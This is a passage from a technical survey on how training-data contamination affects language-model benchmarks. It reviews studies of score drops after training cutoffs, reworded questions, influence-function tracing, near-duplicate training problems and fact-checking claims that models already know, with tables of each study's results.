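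The repeat of *ResearchBench* on papers from after July 2024 has a similar problem in one of its three tasks. GPT-4o scored 45.7% on the full set and 45.2% on the later papers when choosing papers that could inspire a hypothesis, and 53.4% and 53.2% when composing the hypothesis. But its score for ranking competing hypotheses rose from 27.0% to 35.0%, and most other models also improved by several points. *ResearchBench* describes all these differences as normal sampling variation, but that is hard to accept when so many models improved. All the papers came after GPT-4o's cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain its rise. Most likely, the later comparisons were easier.

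Mathematics problems avoid one of the difficulties with news, because nobody needs to know any recent facts to solve a problem set in 2025. A drop would therefore be better evidence that solutions to earlier problems had leaked. For ProofBench, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, took 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025. Experts marked three models' proofs from 0 to 7. The last column in this table, calculated from the paper's figures for each contest, gives every contest equal weight:

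| Model | Stated cutoff | Mean before (problems) | Mean after (problems) | Gap | Gap with contests weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | June 2024 | 3.02 (92) | 2.59 (53) | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jan 2025 | 2.73 (116) | 1.72 (29) | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 1.95 (98) | 1.55 (47) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

All three models did worse overall on the later problems, but the mix of contests had also changed. Average marks were highest on the Putnam, an American university contest and one of six in ProofBench, which has no Putnam problems from 2025. The hardest contest, a selection test for the American olympiad team, supplied 6 of the 92 problems from before o3's cutoff and 12 of the 53 from after it. When each contest counts equally, the gap between o3's scores on earlier and later problems disappears.

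Gemini's gap remains, but much of it comes from one contest. On the six problems of the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini averaged 1.0, compared with 3.1 on earlier years' problems, while o3 averaged 5.2, compared with 3.7. The contest took place after both models' cutoffs, so neither result can come from leaked solutions. With so few problems, a model can score low by chance, and the resulting gap can look like contamination.

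The December 2024 Putnam allows a small version of the two-model comparison, since only Gemini's stated cutoff came after it. Gemini averaged 3.2, between o3's 3.0 and DeepSeek-R1's 3.4. Compared with the previous year, Gemini and o3 scored slightly lower, while DeepSeek-R1 improved by almost a point. These results don't suggest that Gemini had an advantage, but the evidence is weak because there were only twelve problems and Gemini may have seen few solutions in the last weeks before its cutoff. Ma and colleagues attribute the overall drop to either contamination or difficulty with novel problems. They recommend testing on contests from the last three to six months.

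Testers can partly control for difficulty if they can measure it without using a model's scores, and computer programs are well suited to this. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 210 solutions to problems on the practice site LeetCode, all with a cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent routes through a program) above 10. The model receives a record of the steps a program took and has to find an input that makes it take exactly the same steps. The records average 233 statements, 103 of which are loops or conditions. A tester could use such counts to match programs from before the cutoff with equally complex ones from after it before comparing scores, although two programs with the same counts can still differ in difficulty.

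### When scores do not fall

In some tests, the cutoff makes almost no difference. Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025), in *Matter-of-Fact*, had a language model extract claims from materials-science papers published between January 2022 and April 2025, and write a false counterpart for each. The tested models had to judge which claims were feasible, a task on which guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

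| Model | Stated cutoff | Before (claims) | After (claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Sept 2023 | 66.1 (3,236) | 66.4 (5,124) |
| o4-mini | May 2024 | 69.4 (5,168) | 70.5 (3,192) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 67.2 (6,130) | 66.1 (2,230) |

The differences are about one point or less, and two of the three models did slightly better on the later papers. The 8,400 claims come from only about 500 papers, so the results don't rule out a gap of a few points.

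When Jansen and colleagues gave o4-mini the source paper, it judged 96% of the claims correctly, and Claude judged all of a smaller set correctly. If the models had been able to recall many of the papers from before the cutoff in detail, they would have scored far above 70% on claims from those papers. Jansen and colleagues reasonably conclude that contamination played no significant role in the scores.

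The papers may still have been in the training data, since a model may retain little detail from a paper that appeared there only once. It would then have to use general knowledge of materials, which changes slowly and is equally useful for papers from 2022 and 2025. The wording of the questions may also matter, because a different question about the same paper could depend more on recall. And as *NewTerm* shows, easier material after a cutoff can offset a real drop in scores.

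These results help explain why the studies disagree. Scores drop most clearly on questions about particular events, where a model needs a specific fact. They change little on tests of feasibility or scientific inspiration, where general knowledge can supply much of the answer. ProofBench falls between these groups, with a drop that could come from leaked solutions or from the choice of contests.

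### Leakage and the life of a benchmark

Benchmark builders also hope that preventing leakage will delay saturation, the point at which the best models score too similarly for a benchmark to distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that keeping the test data private did not slow saturation. This suggests that leaked answers are not the main reason benchmarks saturate.

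The comparison has confounders, since private and public benchmarks may differ in subject, age and difficulty, and private tests can also leak. Still, the finding suggests that benchmarks become less useful largely because models improve or developers train them on similar tasks, which can happen even when a test is private.

Preventing leakage makes scores more trustworthy, but it does not keep a benchmark difficult. A builder who replaces the questions every year also has to make them harder as models improve.

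## Experiments that reword questions from the same source

Researchers can narrow down why a model's accuracy drops after its training cutoff by writing two kinds of question from the same documents. If accuracy drops at the cutoff for only one kind, the drop depends on how the questions are written as well as on what the model was trained on.

### Theorems and blanks

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research mathematics, turns statements from papers into questions with checkable answers. Models did no worse on papers published after their cutoffs, which was surprising because arXiv papers are common in training data. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with more models, a longer period and physics as well as mathematics.

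They collected 20,277 arXiv papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions from the theorems. Each question had to have one definite answer and need more than five steps of reasoning. GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690. The final 1,643 questions come from 1,098 papers.

One question concerns a sequence of numbers between −K and K that only rises or only falls, and so must converge. It asks how far along the sequence one must look to be sure of finding a stretch, with length set by a function g, in which all the terms lie within ε of each other. The paper's answer is to start at 0 and apply the step n → n + g(n) a total of ⌈2K/ε⌉ times. A model could recall this formula or work it out, since a sequence confined to a range of 2K can move by ε at most 2K/ε times. Any larger number would also be correct, so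 the answer is less definite than the rules require. The result is also older than the 2024 paper, since the mathematician Terence Tao discussed essentially the same principle on his blog in 2007.

Eight models answered the questions without web search. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from papers before each model's cutoff to papers after it:

| Model | Cutoff used | Mathematics | Physics |
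|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Oct 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Aug 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| o3-mini | Oct 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |

The 16 changes average +2.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. Comparing only the two to five months on either side of each cutoff also showed no consistent drop.

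The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 changes as independent. All eight models answered the same questions, so easier questions in later months would raise all their scores together. Most of the rise comes from physics, where scores rose by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 0.8 in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues call the rise a puzzle and suggest that the growing number of arXiv papers may include more trivial ones. If the later questions were easier, they could have hidden a small drop.

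The results for single models are also noisy. The table lists the same cutoff for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so both have the same questions before and after it, yet in mathematics o3-mini lost 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 gained 2.2. With only about 33 mathematics questions per month, and at most six months of questions before that cutoff, chance could easily produce gaps of this size.

Some of the cutoff dates may also be wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), took them from a list on GitHub, which gives October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1. ProofBench, the collection of contest proofs, uses July 2024 for the same model. If the later date is right, the comparison treats nine months of papers as published after the cutoff when they were published before it.

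For their second kind of question, Zhang and colleagues used the abstracts of the papers. A cloze question is a fill-in-the-blank question made by removing words from an existing text. o4-mini removed five meaningful terms from each abstract, and people checked the results. Another copy of o4-mini marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 94% of a sample of 500. Three models filled the blanks for 400 of the new papers, and three others did so for the *RealMath* papers:

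| Model | Papers | Before cutoff (%) | After cutoff (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | *RealMath* | 33.86 | 30.03 | −3.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | *RealMath* | 48.14 | 42.89 | −5.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *RealMath* | 45.07 | 41.53 | −3.54 |
| o4-mini | *Test of Time* | 49.70 | 49.00 | −0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | *Test of Time* | 40.00 | 37.70 | −2.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | *Test of Time* | 34.20 | 32.70 | −1.50 |

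Zhang and colleagues also scored the answers with two standard measures of word overlap. Across all three scoring methods, the gaps range from +0.51 to −6.60 points, and 17 of the 18 are drops.

The drops are largest for the *RealMath* papers and small for the 400 new papers, on which the same three models also answered the theorem questions. The new papers supply 2,000 blanks, and with that many, chance alone could produce a gap of two points. The evidence that wording matters therefore comes more from the consistent direction of the results than from the size of any one drop. All three models did better after their cutoffs on the theorem questions in both subjects, and worse on the blanks.

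The cloze scores also show that little of the accuracy came from recall. o4-mini correctly filled 49% of the blanks in abstracts published after its cutoff, so it must have worked out most of its correct answers from the context and its knowledge of the field. Some blanks required little inference or knowledge. For example, one abstract introduces "the [blank] Schur process" and includes the missing word, "symplectic", a few lines later.

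### Rewording existing questions

Zhang and colleagues then used o4-mini to reword 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, dated May 2023 to March 2024. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of dated problems from programming contests, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on its later problems. The rewording changed the names, the setting and the values in the test cases but kept the method of solution. For example, a problem about matching round brackets became one about square brackets, and one about two numbers that add up to a target became one about two weights. On the reworded problems, neither model did clearly worse on the later ones.

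That would make sense if the models had memorised solutions to the earlier problems and no longer recognised them. But Zhang and colleagues published this result as a graph, without estimating the change or its margin of error. Rewriting test cases can also introduce mistakes. A problem with a wrong expected output is unsolvable whatever its date, and enough such problems would shrink any gap between earlier and later ones.

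The last rewording test used Wikipedia's Current Events pages. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from dated lines of text, and o4-mini reworded each question but left the answer options alone. These are the gaps between events before and after the cutoff, in percentage points:

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |
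| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |

Rewording moved each gap up by two to four points, but about two-thirds of GPT-4o mini's drop remained. Rewording therefore weakens the pattern but does not always remove it. GPT-4o mini's drop probably persists because it partly reflects missing knowledge, which rewording cannot supply.

GPT-4's result is harder to explain. Blocking recall could close a gap, but it shouldn't make a model do better on events it has never read about than on events it has. Either the later questions were easier or the figures are too noisy for a difference of a few points to be meaningful.

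### Tracing answers to training documents

None of these tests shows which documents a model drew on. Zhang and colleagues investigated this with influence functions, which estimate how much one training document contributed to a particular answer. The most direct method would be to train the model again without the document and see whether the answer became less likely. That is far too expensive, so an influence function approximates the effect from the finished model:

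influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here *z* is the training document and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *L* is the model's error in predicting the document, so −∇L is the direction in which training on that document pushes the weights. The matrix *G* corrects for the model being more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. *f* is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer. A high score means that training on the document moved the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

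The method needs a model with public training data. Zhang and colleagues chose a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and 40 arXiv papers known to be in its training data. They wrote one cloze question and one theorem question from each paper, then ranked documents by their influence on the answers:

| Rank of the source paper | Cloze questions | Model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
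| In the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The sample is only 40 papers, the most that one processor could handle in a day, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The true rate for first place is plausibly between about 62% and 88% for cloze questions and between about 9% and 32% for model-written ones.

The ranking covered only 10,000 documents, including the 40 papers. The full training corpus contains many more papers on the same topics, and some of them would probably outrank the source. A cloze question also repeats most of the abstract, so shared wording may explain part of its link to the source.

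The lower figure for model-written questions, seven papers out of 40, is still far above chance, since random rankings would put a given paper first only once in 10,000 times. Rewriting weakened the link to the source but did not remove it. The scores don't measure whether OLMo 2 answered correctly, or whether it would have done worse without the papers.

### Protection or concealment

These results may mean that rewriting stops a model from recalling the source, in which case a builder can safely make a test from old material. Or the model may still benefit from its training, but without a drop in its scores at the cutoff. Rewriting would then hide contamination from one of the most common checks for it.

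*Beyond Memorization* argued that using questions with many reasoning steps protects against memorisation, because such questions are too far from the original text for memorised passages to help. *Test of Time* is more cautious. It describes post-cutoff decay as a fragile signal, warns that contamination can be present without a drop, and recommends checking the result against other detection methods. The LiveCodeBench test also undermines the explanation in *Beyond Memorization*, since the drop disappeared after round brackets were swapped for square ones, which adds no reasoning steps.

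Deciding between the readings requires two copies of a model, one trained on the source and one not, that both answer the rewritten questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, ran this kind of experiment on existing benchmarks. They chose ten models that three detection methods had found to be clean and trained each one on a benchmark's questions. In the milder version, the model saw the questions once, mixed with 20,000 other examples. They then tested 20 ways of updating the questions, and scored each on two measures:

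resistance = 1 − (share of updated questions on which training on the originals changes the result),

fidelity = 1 − (share of questions on which a clean model's result differs between the original and the update).

High resistance means that having seen the originals makes little difference, while high fidelity means that the updated test still measures roughly the same thing. For MMLU, the benchmark of school and professional subjects, the averages after mild contamination were:

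| Update | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New question on basic facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |
| New question on relationships between concepts | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Training on the original questions changed the models' results on 11.8% of the unaltered questions and 11.2% of those reworded with synonyms, so light rewording offered almost no protection. None of the 16 methods that kept a question's meaning did significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. Training changed only about 3% of results on new questions that a model wrote from the old ones. Part of that improvement may come from the new questions being easier, because a model that already answers a question correctly cannot gain from having seen the original.

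New questions also test something different from the originals. One original question asks what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce, while the new version asks how this reaction compares with other reactions between acids and bases. Even a rewording meant to keep the meaning can change the correct answer. One rewording added a preamble about the United States to the question "At what age can you vote?", which made the original answer incorrect.

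RepliQA, a benchmark about invented people and places, is the closest of the five to a test of recent concepts, because a model that hasn't been trained on it has no information about its subjects. Training on the original questions changed 29% of the results on those same questions, 23% when they were reworded with synonyms, and only 3% when they were translated into Chinese. The wording of a question can therefore make a large difference when the facts are newly learned.

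Sun and colleagues' results therefore support the view that newly written questions protect against leakage, as do the influence rankings. Their results for light rewording are harder to reconcile with LiveCodeBench, where such changes seemed to protect well enough. Sun and colleagues trained their models directly on the test questions, which may leave a stronger memory than a few web pages in a huge corpus.

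### Training on the same problem in other words

The best evidence that contamination can stay hidden comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who searched Olmo 3's training data and found near copies of most of the programming problems they checked. They call these near copies semantic duplicates, and training on them is soft contamination. A training item is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording.

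In one MBPP exercise, for instance, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any section of a string. In a training example, the task is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the exercise into the training problem, although the two texts have little in common.

To count such pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues converted every text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each test item, they took the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash classified these matches, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the ones it had accepted. They also labelled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini 3 Flash identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task, but for CodeForces it missed 30% of the pairs in which the training problem was a more general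 version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of unrelated or insufficient matches. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Ordinary paraphrases made up only 10% of the classified CodeForces pairs and 19% of the classified MBPP pairs. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements were different but the same algorithm solved both. A benchmark builder who has a language model rewrite an old problem may therefore produce just another version of a problem that the training data already contains in several forms.

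Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on exact or near copies of half of each benchmark, along with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Benchmark and training | Before training | Half with copies | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR, new stories with the same clues | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
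| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP, near copies | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

The MuSR questions are murder mysteries, and GPT-4 wrote the new stories from the clues behind the original ones. Training on these stories raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. If the half with copies had come from before a cutoff and the other half from after it, a before-and-after comparison would have shown no drop, despite the large effect of the training.

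For MBPP, exact copies leave a gap of 14 points between the halves, which such a comparison would probably detect. Near copies leave a gap of only 1.5 points, even though accuracy on the other half rose by 7 points. The experiment reworded the training items instead of the test items, so it does not directly repeat *Test of Time*. But it shows how training can raise scores on both sides of a cutoff and leave no decay after it.

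The effect isn't universal. Paraphrases barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and combining paraphrases with reordered clues and new categories lowered accuracy by almost nine points. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of these puzzles because of a mistake its developers have since corrected.

The worked solutions probably contributed to the gains too. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, accuracy on MuSR reached only about 82%. But practice on merely similar texts doesn't explain the result, since training on the closest matches that weren't near copies left MuSR accuracy between 65% and 69%.

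It is less clear whether the models learned a general skill. Training on near copies of MBPP raised Olmo 3's accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of what it learned helped on a different benchmark. Training on MuSR did not improve its accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement.

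Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. If the score rises only on the main benchmark, this suggests that the model has been trained on that benchmark's type of question. The check doesn't need a cutoff date, so it can reveal an advantage that is the same for old and new questions.

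## Tests of what models already know about new and invented concepts

A model's total score does not show which questions it could have answered without the source. Testers can identify these questions by asking the model what it knows about each item before showing it any evidence. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for fact-checking, where benchmark builders had assumed that claims published after a model's cutoff were free of contamination. Comparisons of scores on claims from before and after the cutoff had not settled whether that assumption was correct. Of three that the paper cites, one found lower scores after the cutoff, one found no abrupt drop, and one found a drop only for true claims.

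### Fact-checks written from memory

An automatic fact-checker receives a claim, searches the web for evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. He and colleagues collected 901 English claims that professional fact-checkers covered from October to December 2025. They merged duplicates and used GPT-4o mini to remove claims whose wording gave away the verdict, such as "a fake video". For comparison, they used 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark whose newest claim dates from October 2020.

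Six models then wrote a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. GPT-4o mini extracted the pieces of evidence from each model's article and from the human fact-checkers' article on the same claim. A program paired the two sets of evidence one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity, and calculated

s = (total similarity of the pairs) / (number of pieces in the human article).

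One claim was that Barron Trump, a son of the US president, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The human article gives his birth date and the minimum age for senators. Suppose the human article also reported that no announcement could be found, while the model's article contained only the two facts about age. If those two facts had similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to their counterparts in the human article, the score would be (0.9 + 0.8 + 0) / 3, or about 0.57. If the human article didn't mention the missing announcement, the score would be 0.85.

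He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways, one based on shared words and two on meaning. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if it scored at least 25% on the first measure and at least 60% on both others. By this rule, 17.09% to 29.30% of the new claims were potentially contaminated, depending on the model.

Two of the six models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, have no published cutoffs, so the claims may not be new to them. Alibaba's model, Qwen3.5, has the highest share of flagged claims, and He and colleagues suggest that its training data may extend into the last quarter of 2025. Without these two models, the range of shares narrows to 17.09% to 22.97%.

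Among the other four models, a later cutoff did not lead to more flagged claims. GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, had 22.97% of claims flagged, while GPT-5.2, with a cutoff almost two years later, had 17.09%. Training data from just before the claims appeared therefore cannot explain most of the result.

### Old facts in new claims

He and colleagues examined four claims that all three measures had flagged for all six models. Three of them restate or misstate old facts. One is that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. Another is that an English town cancelled its New Year fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. The third is that British residents over 60 can stop paying the television licence fee, although the free licence has long been limited to people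 aged 75 and over, with conditions since 2020. Fact-checkers covered all three in November or December 2025, but the facts could have appeared in training data from 2023 or earlier.

The Barron Trump claim was new, but a model could combine two old facts to reject it. He was born in March 2006, and senators must be at least 30, so he would be too young in 2028. This shows that he could not serve, but it doesn't rule out an announcement. A careful fact-checker would still search for one, while a model relying on its memory might reject the claim because of his age alone.

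In all four cases, the answer follows from older knowledge, which the premise rules out. The cases illustrate two ways this happens, but we cannot tell from four selected examples how many of the flagged claims have the same causes.

### Whether this is contamination

He and colleagues call a claim contaminated if the model already knows enough to match the human fact-checkers' evidence. Other definitions are narrower. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* counts contamination only when benchmark examples, or paraphrases, translations or discussions derived from them, appear in the training data. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented facts for studying memorisation, uses the term for the leaking of test samples or other information about the test. Learning about the 1986 law from an encyclopedia would not count as contamination under either of these narrower definitions.

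The broader definition suits a benchmark meant to measure how well a system finds evidence, because a model that already knows the evidence can skip the search. But people often circulate old stories as if they were new, and a useful fact-checker should recognise them. Removing every familiar claim would therefore make a benchmark less realistic if it is meant to measure performance on the claims people encounter.

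*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores measure, treats leaked items and memorised related information as separate threats to a test's validity. This distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Replacing a leaked claim with a newly published one works only until the new claim leaks too. But some new claims will repeat old stories, so to exclude prior knowledge a builder has to check what each claim depends on as well as its date.

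### How reliable the flags are

Two people with expertise in journalism or fact-checking labelled 180 of the new claims, and He and colleagues used these labels to set the 60% threshold. The two people agreed with each other on 97.8% of the claims, but the two meaning-based measures matched their labels on only 75.6% and 82.2%. These last two figures are probably slightly too high, because they come from the same claims used to set the threshold.

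Requiring all three measures to agree should remove many false alarms. The meaning-based measures alone would have flagged 36% to 56% of the claims, depending on the model and the measure. But He and colleagues do not report how well the combined rule matches the human labels, so the error rate for the 17% to 29% range is unknown.

The scores on the older benchmark, AVeriTeC, suggest that the two meaning-based measures are also a weak test of knowledge. Every AVeriTeC claim predates the known cutoffs by about three years or more, yet the models averaged only 62% to 67% on these measures, compared with 53% to 60% on the new claims. Much of the score probably comes from the resemblance between two articles on the same subject, whether or not the model knows the facts. For example, a sentence that wrongly gives the age for a free television licence as 60 is very similar to one that correctly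 gives it as 75.

### What the higher scores show

He and colleagues then gave the models a web search tool and ran them as fact-checkers. They compared accuracy and Macro-F1 on the flagged claims with the results on the rest. For a single verdict, such as "refuted", F1 is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's "refuted" verdicts that are correct, and R is the share of refuted claims that it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average over the three verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The gaps in the table show how many points higher each model scored on the flagged claims:

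| Model | Stated cutoff | Claims flagged (%) | Accuracy gap | Macro-F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Aug 2025 | 17.09 | 8.16 | 4.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | Oct 2023 | 22.97 | 9.60 | 9.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | 22.86 | 10.50 | 8.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2025 | 20.09 | 7.78 | 11.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | unknown | 20.31 | 5.00 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3.5 | unknown | 29.30 | 10.88 | 10.31 |

The drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash had the best Macro-F1 on the flagged claims but came fourth on the unflagged ones, where GPT-5.2 led. The top three models on the unflagged claims were within a third of a point of each other, so the change in ranking matters less than it seems to.

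The headline figure of 11.34 points compares two parts of the benchmark, so it is larger than the effect on a model's overall score. Fewer than a third of the 901 claims are flagged, and based on the table, including them raises overall accuracy by only about one to three points.

The flagged claims may also be easier for any fact-checker to check. The web has many more pages about a law from 1986 than about last week's rumour, so even a model with no prior knowledge could find the evidence quickly. He and colleagues showed that the two groups of claims are similar in topic and style, but that comparison doesn't measure how easy the evidence is to find.

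He and colleagues also studied the search queries of Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both models switched to a different aspect of the topic less often on flagged claims than on other claims. Qwen3.5, for example, switched 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per other claim. They conclude that prior knowledge helps the models find the evidence more directly, but the models might also switch less if the flagged claims were easier. A stronger test would use claims flagged for one model but not for another. If prior knowledge caused the gap, only the first model should do better on them.

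Finally, He and colleagues kept only the 154 claims that none of the three measures had flagged for any model. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on these, with a Macro-F1 of 55.93%. The set is small and skewed towards one verdict, "refuted", which is correct for 105 of the claims. A program that always answered "refuted" would be right 68% of the time, more often than any of the six models, but its Macro-F1 would be only 27%.

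### Telling new concepts from fictitious ones

A simpler way to test prior knowledge is to show a model only a concept's name and ask how real it seems. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, ran such a test with real and fictitious concepts from four areas: supplement ingredients, cosmetic ingredients, employment law and housing law. They collected 25 real concepts per area in each of three groups:

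- Known concepts, such as creatine and the Fair Housing Act, had been public for decades.
- Recent concepts first became public in 2023, before all the stated cutoffs.
- New concepts first became public between 1 February and 22 September 2026, after all the stated cutoffs.

Davidson and colleagues dated concepts unusually strictly. For a law, they used the date a legislator introduced the bill instead of the date it was signed. They rejected any ingredient with an earlier patent, trademark or research paper. Most candidates failed this check, which suggests that benchmarks based on official dates will include many older concepts. Claude Opus 5.5 searched for earlier mentions and they checked some of its sources, so the search may have missed mentions that were not indexed.

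The fictitious concepts included "Arctic Cloudberry Ferment" and "Lease Renewal Notice Addendum". Each model scored the names in batches of five. The reported result is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real concept receives a higher score than a randomly chosen fictitious one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Known | Recent | New |
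|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jan 2026 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.992 | 0.661 | 0.563 |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 1.000 | 0.782 | 0.641 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Aug 2025 | 0.998 | 0.721 | 0.600 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Jan 2025 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.705 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Jan 2025 | 0.996 | 0.798 | 0.645 |
| Grok 4.3 | Dec 2025 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.646 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | not disclosed | 0.983 | 0.701 | 0.618 |

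All eight models separated the known concepts from the fictitious ones almost perfectly, but did poorly with the new ones. The known concepts are also much more famous, so the fairest comparison is between the recent and new groups. Davidson and colleagues limited both groups to obscure concepts without a Wikipedia article and with names of similar length and form. The drop in performance from the recent group to the new one therefore probably reflects what the models learned in training.

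However, a model's failure to recognise a concept does not show that the concept appeared after its training cutoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.536 on cosmetic ingredients from 2023, barely better than guessing, although its training data extends at least a year past that date. A benchmark builder who kept every concept a model failed to recognise would therefore keep many that were public before its cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised recent concepts best despite having one of the earliest cutoffs.

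A high recognition score can also be misleading. On new employment laws, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.815 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.809, although the laws were proposed after their cutoffs. The form of the names may have helped, since many of the real laws are named with a pattern such as a state, a title and the word "Act", while the fictitious employment concepts include "Position Grade Banding Schedule". A test of this kind needs real concepts from after the cutoff as a baseline, because a model with no knowledge of the concepts does not always score 0.5.

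### Building concepts that do not exist

If models can hardly tell new concepts from fictitious ones, a builder might use fictitious concepts and avoid the problem of dates altogether. Yin, Huang and Wan (2023), in *ALCUNA*, built a large benchmark this way. They started from the Encyclopedia of Life, a database that describes about 2.4 million species and other biological groups by their properties. A program picks a group of related organisms, chooses one as the parent and treats the others as its siblings. It then makes a new organism in four operations. In the example that gave the benchmark its name, the parent is the alpaca and the sibling is the vicuña:

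| Operation | Effect | Example for the "Alcuna" |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity | Keeps a property of the parent | The alpaca's diet |
| Variation | Changes a property | A body mass other than the alpaca's 60 kg |
| Dropout | Removes a property | No life span given |
| Extension | Adds a property from a sibling | The vicuña's date of first appearance |

The program varies a number by adding random noise scaled to about a tenth of the number's value. For other properties, it copies a value from a sibling. If the parent has a relation to another organism, the program may replace that organism with one of its relatives, so "eaten by cougars" might become "eaten by jaguars". Finally, it creates a new name by joining pieces of related organisms' names.

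The benchmark has 84,351 questions about 3,554 artificial organisms. ChatGPT wrote question templates with a blank for the organism's name, and a program filled in the names. People checked 100 questions about single properties, of which 98% were correct, and 100 that link several facts, of which 95% were correct.

Each question comes with a description of the organism. Some questions test whether a model can read the description, while others ask about properties that differ from the parent organism's. The hardest questions require a model to combine the description with what it already knows. For instance, a model may read that jaguars eat the Alcuna and have to recall which animals compete with jaguars. Yin and colleagues removed questions that depended on facts the tested models did not know, so that a wrong answer would not simply reflect a gap in the model's knowledge of biology.

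Given a few solved examples, ChatGPT answered 75% of the reading questions correctly, 64% of those about differences from the parent, and 42% of those that combined new and old knowledge. Three smaller models scored 27% to 30% on the last type, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models date from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

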